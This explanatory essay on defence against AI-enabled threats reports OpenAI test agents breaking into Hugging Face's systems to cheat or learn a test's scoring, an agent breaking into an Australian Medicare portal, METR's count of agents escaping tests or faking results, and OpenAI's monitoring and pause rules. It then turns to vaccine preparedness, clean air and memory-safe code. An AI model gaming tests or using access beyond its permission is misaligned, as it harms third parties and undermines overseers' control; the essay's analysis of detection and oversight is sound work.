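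Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in the week of 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped the company's staff pick out the important alerts. AI agents then took hours to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company says would usually take days. Commercial AI services had refused to help because the log contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own machines. A company without such machines might have had to do the work by hand.

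Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role this way. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. As with the early signs of Ebola around Mongbwalu, the evidence existed but nobody had connected it.

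### Monitoring the agents and switching them off

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect when you already know what it looked like. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, which they didn't do on 27 June. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than faster detection.

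It could also cause many interruptions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 30,000 harmless agents were running and one in 1,000 set off a false alarm, staff would have 30 alarms to investigate. Better monitoring models could reduce that number, so computing power should help.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that all related models were shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage, and of models derived from it. A pause like this needs no new design, testing or manufacturing, so a company can impose it once it has decided to and has found every copy. But it works only while the company controls every copy, and it doesn't correct whatever made the model behave badly. The tests that OpenAI resumed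 on 7 July show the danger of restarting before anyone understands the problem.

Understanding it took several more weeks. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 extremely long records to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

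OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The difference could affect the fix, because developers need to know what behaviour to train out of the next model.

OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers did not check OpenAI's account of its response or its planned remedies. The dates in the table, including those of the missed warnings, therefore come mostly from OpenAI's own account. The company had little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes, but it might have left some out.

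### Eighty-four days to report a breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

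OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The delay had roughly three parts:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 20 July | 32 | Nobody knew about the breach |
| 20 July to 12 August | At most 23 | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its old records and found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |

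The review covered "billions" of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. People could never have read that many, so computing evidently made the discovery possible. An instant review would have cut the total from 84 days to 61. Telling the government on 12 August would have cut the total to 55 without any extra computing power.

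OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports. Checking first can prevent false alarms, which waste recipients' time, but OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. For four weeks, OpenAI knew of a flaw that gave access to an Australian government server. The server's owner didn't know about the flaw, and someone else could have found it.

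The government's response was also slow. OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day, and nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours as a result. A weekend then passed before the agency began to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

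### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

Hugging Face found its intruder and told the public. The Medicare agency didn't notice its own breach, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, both incidents might still be unknown.

The known cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because a breach never enters the record if the victim notices nothing and the developer doesn't search. Developers may also have stopped many small incidents within minutes and never announced them, which would make detection look slower than it is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents breaking out of tests, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions. That number depends heavily on which companies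 looked and what they chose to share.

Recent months will also tend to look safer than they were, because victims learn of breaches late. With a delay of 84 days, the victim of a breach on 1 October would hear about it on 24 December.

Companies may have less reason to report incidents if doing so brings them trouble. Australia is investigating whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of the wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Companies would have more reason to report incidents if the law required it and penalized silence more heavily than the incident itself.

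Nobody may ever know whether someone used the gap in DNA screening before the update, because an order that passes screening raises no alarm. Companies that kept their old orders could run the updated software on them, much as OpenAI searched its old records. This would take little computing power, but the companies would have to be willing to do it.

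## Countermeasures prepared before a threat appears

The makers of DNA screening software fixed a gap in it before any known attack because researchers had looked for such gaps. Vaccine developers can also start early, and two outbreaks in Uganda show how much time that saves.

In September 2022 Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, which is related to the usual Ebola virus but had no licensed vaccine. Researchers had designed several candidates, but the first doses reached the country 79 days after the declaration, when the last known patient had already recovered. When the virus returned in January 2025, researchers began a vaccine trial within four days of the outbreak's confirmation, as Xinhua's *WHO welcomes Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda* (2025) reports. They had written a trial plan and trained staff during the 2022 outbreak, and already had doses stored in Uganda, according to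 Sada El-Balad's *أوغندا ومنظمة الصحة العالمية تطلقان أول تجربة لقاح ضد فيروس الإيبولا*.

The table adds three other outbreaks of related viruses.

| Outbreak | What defenders had at the start | Days from declaration to first vaccination | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola (Zaire species), eastern DRC, 2018–20 | A proven vaccine and doses | 7 | Almost 3,500 |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Candidates, but no doses ready | Outbreak ended first | 164 |
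| Marburg virus, Rwanda, 2024 | A candidate that had passed a small safety trial, and some doses | 9 | 66 |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | A candidate, doses in the country and a trial plan | 4 | 14 |
| Bundibugyo virus, DRC, 2026 | Designs and data for related viruses | 199, for a matched vaccine | More than 12,100 by 30 November |

Rwanda declared its Marburg outbreak on 27 September 2024. The Sabin Vaccine Institute, a US non-profit, delivered about 700 doses within eight days, and health workers eventually vaccinated about 1,700 people. But laboratories had confirmed roughly 50 of the 66 cases by the day vaccination began, and a vaccine takes a week or more to give protection. Most patients were health workers in Kigali, so isolating patients and protecting staff could stop much of the spread. The early vaccinations had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they helped contain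 the outbreak.

Uganda's 2025 trial was randomised but had too few cases to give a clear answer. Graphic Online's *Uganda begins Ebola vaccine trial after new outbreak* reports that officials had listed 234 contacts of patients. Suppose 5 per cent of them would normally have fallen ill, and researchers vaccinated half immediately. They would expect about six cases in the unvaccinated half and, if the vaccine halved the risk, about three in the vaccinated half. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. Ordinary containment probably did the most to control the outbreaks in both countries, though the vaccines may have helped.

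Even a proven vaccine can take a long time to end an outbreak. In *The 100-Day Imperative*, Hatchett (2026) writes that authorities detected the 2018 Ebola epidemic at only 26 suspected cases and had a matched vaccine from the first day. The epidemic still lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people, in a region where fighting often kept health workers from reaching patients' contacts. Hatchett, who runs CEPI, thinks the vaccine was critical in ending it.

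### One virus from each family

Because too many viruses might infect people to prepare a vaccine for each, researchers using the prototype-pathogen approach study one or a few members of each virus family in depth. They find the protein that the immune system needs to recognise, work out its shape, test a vaccine in people and keep the design and the data. When a related virus appears, they can insert its genetic sequence into the design and reuse much of the rest.

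For coronaviruses, the most useful result was a way to stabilise the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. Many of the antibodies that block infection recognise the earlier shape, but a spike made in a laboratory tends to change into the later one. Scientists had faced the same problem with RSV, a virus that causes lung infections in infants, and in 2013 a US government team managed to hold the equivalent protein in RSV in its early shape.

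By 2017, some of the same scientists and their colleagues had done this for the MERS virus. They replaced two of the spike's more than 1,300 amino acids with proline, a stiff amino acid that keeps the spring from extending. Cells also produced over 50 times as much of the altered protein as of the original. When the COVID-19 sequence appeared in January 2020, they found the two matching positions by comparing the sequences, which a computer can do in seconds, and made the same change. Learning which positions to change had taken years of experiments.

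The stabilised spike doesn't fully explain the vaccines' success. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used it, but AstraZeneca's vaccine protected people well without it. The first vaccine from the German company CureVac also used it but was only about 48 per cent effective.

Computing could shorten the work of designing vaccine proteins. In early 2020, once researchers had measured the shape of the new coronavirus's spike protein, they tested 100 more altered versions. By the end of May they had one with six prolines that cells produced about ten times as well as the earlier version. AI could now predict the shape and narrow down the versions worth making. For an unfamiliar virus family, researchers would still need experiments to find out which antibodies protect people.

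### What was ready for Bundibugyo virus

Decades of work on other Ebola viruses gave developers a starting point for the Bundibugyo response in 2026. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) lists vaccine designs, blood samples from survivors and established research partnerships among the resources they already had. But the fastest vaccine technologies had produced hardly any data on Bundibugyo virus itself.

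The first volunteer received Oxford's vaccine on 24 July, 70 days after the DRC declared the outbreak, according to dates in Benin Web TV's *Ebola Bundibugyo in the DRC* (2026). The trial testing whether the vaccine protects people began 129 days later, on 30 November. If a safety trial had already been completed and doses stored, researchers might have started that trial within days, as they did in Uganda. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026) reports 2,905 confirmed cases by 22 July, so about three-quarters of the cases confirmed by 30 November came after 22 July.

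An earlier vaccine would have prevented only some of these. Vaccinating patients' contacts works only if health workers can find them, and in early August they had seen 78 per cent of listed contacts, short of the 95 per cent goal.

Some delays were logistical and legal rather than scientific. CEPI says that laboratories had the tests, chemicals and survivor samples they needed, but that moving samples and securing cross-border agreements held up their use. Governments could negotiate these agreements between outbreaks, which would require legal work rather than more computing power.

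### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

The G7 countries set up the 100 Days Mission in 2021 to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat, as Devex's *When the next global health crisis strikes, will we be ready* explains. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors progress, found in its January 2026 report that the target was not yet achievable in many areas, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

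IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) reports that research funding was falling for most pathogens, treatments were critically scarce, and most candidates in the pipeline had got no further than phase 1. Early-stage candidates can still be useful, however. Rwanda began vaccinating in nine days with a vaccine that had barely got past phase 1, because doses already existed.

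The Bundibugyo epidemic then tested the system. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, so day 100 fell on 25 August. By then, two vaccines matched to the virus were in phase 1 trials, but IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast* acknowledges that there was no true bedside test, approved treatment or licensed vaccine. Research on treatments moved faster. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) reports that a treatment trial enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks, a record for Ebola.

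The choice of starting date makes the response look faster. If the count begins with the earliest suspected cases in mid-January, day 100 came in late April, before WHO had received any alert. Even a vaccine that met the target would have arrived more than seven months after the virus began spreading.

In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland put the shortage of emergency money for CEPI's Bundibugyo vaccines at $128 million. IPPS closes at the end of February 2027 and is handing its tracking work to a successor. Hatchett says CEPI's next strategy aims to make the world as prepared for other dangerous virus families as it was for Bundibugyo. That would be an improvement, since most families have had far less research, but it would still leave people waiting months for a vaccine.

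### What a vaccine library costs and what it can miss

CEPI originally planned to design up to 15 candidates for the most varied virus families and take a handful through safety and dosing trials. It wanted $3.5 billion over five years to get this started. A 2018 study in *The Lancet Global Health* estimated that taking one vaccine candidate through early phase 2 trials costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing fails. At that price, 100 prototypes would cost $3.1 billion to $6.8 billion, and failures would add much more.

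The library would still cost far less than a pandemic. CEPI puts the output lost to COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion. If a library cut the losses from a similar pandemic by 1 per cent, it would save $138 billion, so spending $3.5 billion on the library would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it were above about 2.5 per cent. But funders have to pay now for products that most of them will never see used.

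Stored candidates also carry risks that small safety trials can miss. In the 1960s an experimental RSV vaccine made infants sicker when they later caught the virus, and two died. Officials therefore have to run a trial before giving a stored vaccine to everyone in an outbreak, even if they can start the trial quickly.

Planners may also prepare for the wrong virus. Before 2009 the US government stockpiled vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, but the next pandemic came from an H1N1 virus. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* notes that the global Ebola stockpile holds only vaccines against the Zaire species, so the DRC had no proven vaccine against the Bundibugyo species. WHO's advisers did not recommend a trial of the stockpiled vaccine, Ervebo, until July. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reports that researchers are now testing whether Ervebo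 reduces severe illness and death, rather than whether it prevents infection. An attacker could also choose a virus outside the library.

Broader vaccines would reduce the harm from a wrong guess. DIOSynVax, the company behind the Cambridge vaccine that produced modest responses in people, is also working on a single vaccine for several haemorrhagic fevers, according to Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*. Its team might make the 10 to 20 best computer designs, test each in the laboratory and keep three to six.

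Designs like these combine features shared by many viruses, so they could help against a new relative of known viruses, but they are much less useful against a virus from a family that nobody has sampled.

### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have often had years to prepare for natural viruses, as they did with coronaviruses. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, 19 years before the current epidemic, but most of that time went unused because companies saw no market for a vaccine.

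AI capabilities may give defenders much less time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that developers with the most computing power will usually encounter a dangerous capability first. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford a given level of performance, but the biggest spenders can also reach higher levels. Leaders can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread, and use their best models for defence. For instance, they could find software flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them.

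If the cost of a given performance halves every *h* months, and the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, the follower will match the leader's present performance after *h* × log₂(*R*) months. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. At that rate, a leader with ten times a follower's budget would have a head start of about 20 months.

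Estimates from 2026 suggest a much shorter gap, with openly released models about four months behind the leading ones overall and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap is shorter probably mainly because people who download an open model don't have to pay to train it. Pilz, Heim and Brown recognise this exception and note that nobody can reverse such a release.

Four months is enough time to write most patches, and many operators could install them in that time. Once a patch exists, if operators fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 55 days, about 21 per cent are still vulnerable after four months and 7 per cent after seven. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would have appeared between August and early November. By 2 November, open-source maintainers had patched only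 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them under Anthropic's programme, so defenders found the flaws first but did not repair most of them within the head start.

The head start looks even less adequate for biology. At four months, it is slightly longer than the 100-day target for a vaccine, which nobody has met, and about a third of the time the fastest COVID-19 vaccine took. Updating the DNA screening programs took more than a year. The leaders also will not always be first, because some biological models need little computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a language model from the same period. A small laboratory could develop a dangerous biological model before any large AI company.

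The lags are only averages based on tests, so a particular capability may spread sooner or later than estimated. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, which gives them extra time. But attackers may steal a leading model or bypass its safeguards, and a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is public. Pilz, Heim and Brown want large developers to test for such capabilities and share the results with governments. Delaying open releases would also lengthen the head start, but only if most companies that make open models agreed.

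### Clean air and protective equipment

Some defences work even if nobody has predicted the specific threat. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation conclude that biology currently favours attackers. Synthesising a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while responding to it costs billions, and an attacker can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens. The summary recommends broader measures such as disinfecting air.

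The measured effects of cleaner air vary a lot. During the 2021–22 school year, researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy. Pupils in the 316 rooms with mechanical ventilation were roughly 74 per cent less likely to catch COVID-19. In a survey of 169 primary schools in the US state of Georgia, schools that had improved ventilation had 39 per cent fewer cases. Neither study was randomised, so well-ventilated schools may have differed in other ways.

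A randomised trial in Australian care homes had weaker results. Ultraviolet lamps in shared areas had no clear effect on respiratory infections in the main analysis, though a second analysis found about 12 per cent fewer. Residents could still infect each other in bedrooms or at close range. Vitalik Buterin's assumption that clean air could cut transmission fourfold is therefore plausible within a well-equipped room but optimistic for a whole society.

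The equipment is fairly cheap. If two portable filters for a classroom cost $500, last five years and need $100 a year for replacement filters and electricity, they cost $8 a year for each of 25 pupils. Covering homes, offices, shops and buses would cost far more, but the benefits would include fewer ordinary colds and influenza infections.

People who have to keep working can use even stronger protective equipment. A properly fitted reusable rubber respirator should cut the particles its wearer inhales by at least 90%. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus spare filters. In March 2020 the US stockpile had about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion.

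Protective equipment helps only if people use it. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9 per cent. Most people in the villages that received masks still didn't wear them, so the result is weak evidence of what near-universal use of good respirators would achieve.

Computers can simulate airflow to show where filters or lamps will work best, and may help engineers design cheaper lamps. But these products already work, and making, installing and maintaining them takes factories, electricians and money, so more computing power would speed up this defence only slightly.

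### Memory-safe code

Computing can help much more directly to build a standing defence for software. In older languages such as C and C++, a program can read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers often use such errors to take control. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Microsoft and Google have each found that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the serious flaws in their major products.

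Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 and under 20 per cent in 2025. Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many of these errors per line as its C and C++ code.

Android improved quickly even though most of its old code stayed in place. Google's explanation is that most flaws are in new code, and that five-year-old code has between a third and a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. But people may have stopped looking for flaws in old code. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel suggests that AI can still find many in old code, which makes replacing it more valuable than Google's figures imply.

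Replacing C code by hand is expensive. If an engineer paid $100 an hour could translate and check 100 lines in an eight-hour day, each line would cost $8, and the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would cost $320 million. In 2024 DARPA started a programme to translate C into Rust automatically. Computers can also run the old and new versions on the same millions of inputs to check that they behave alike. Cheaper computing could remove much of the cost, though maintainers would still have to understand and accept the new code.

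Memory-safe code would probably have stopped Slammer and WannaCry, which used memory errors to spread. It would not have stopped React2Shell or the attacks on Log4j, because the affected software was already written in memory-safe languages and the flaws were in its logic.
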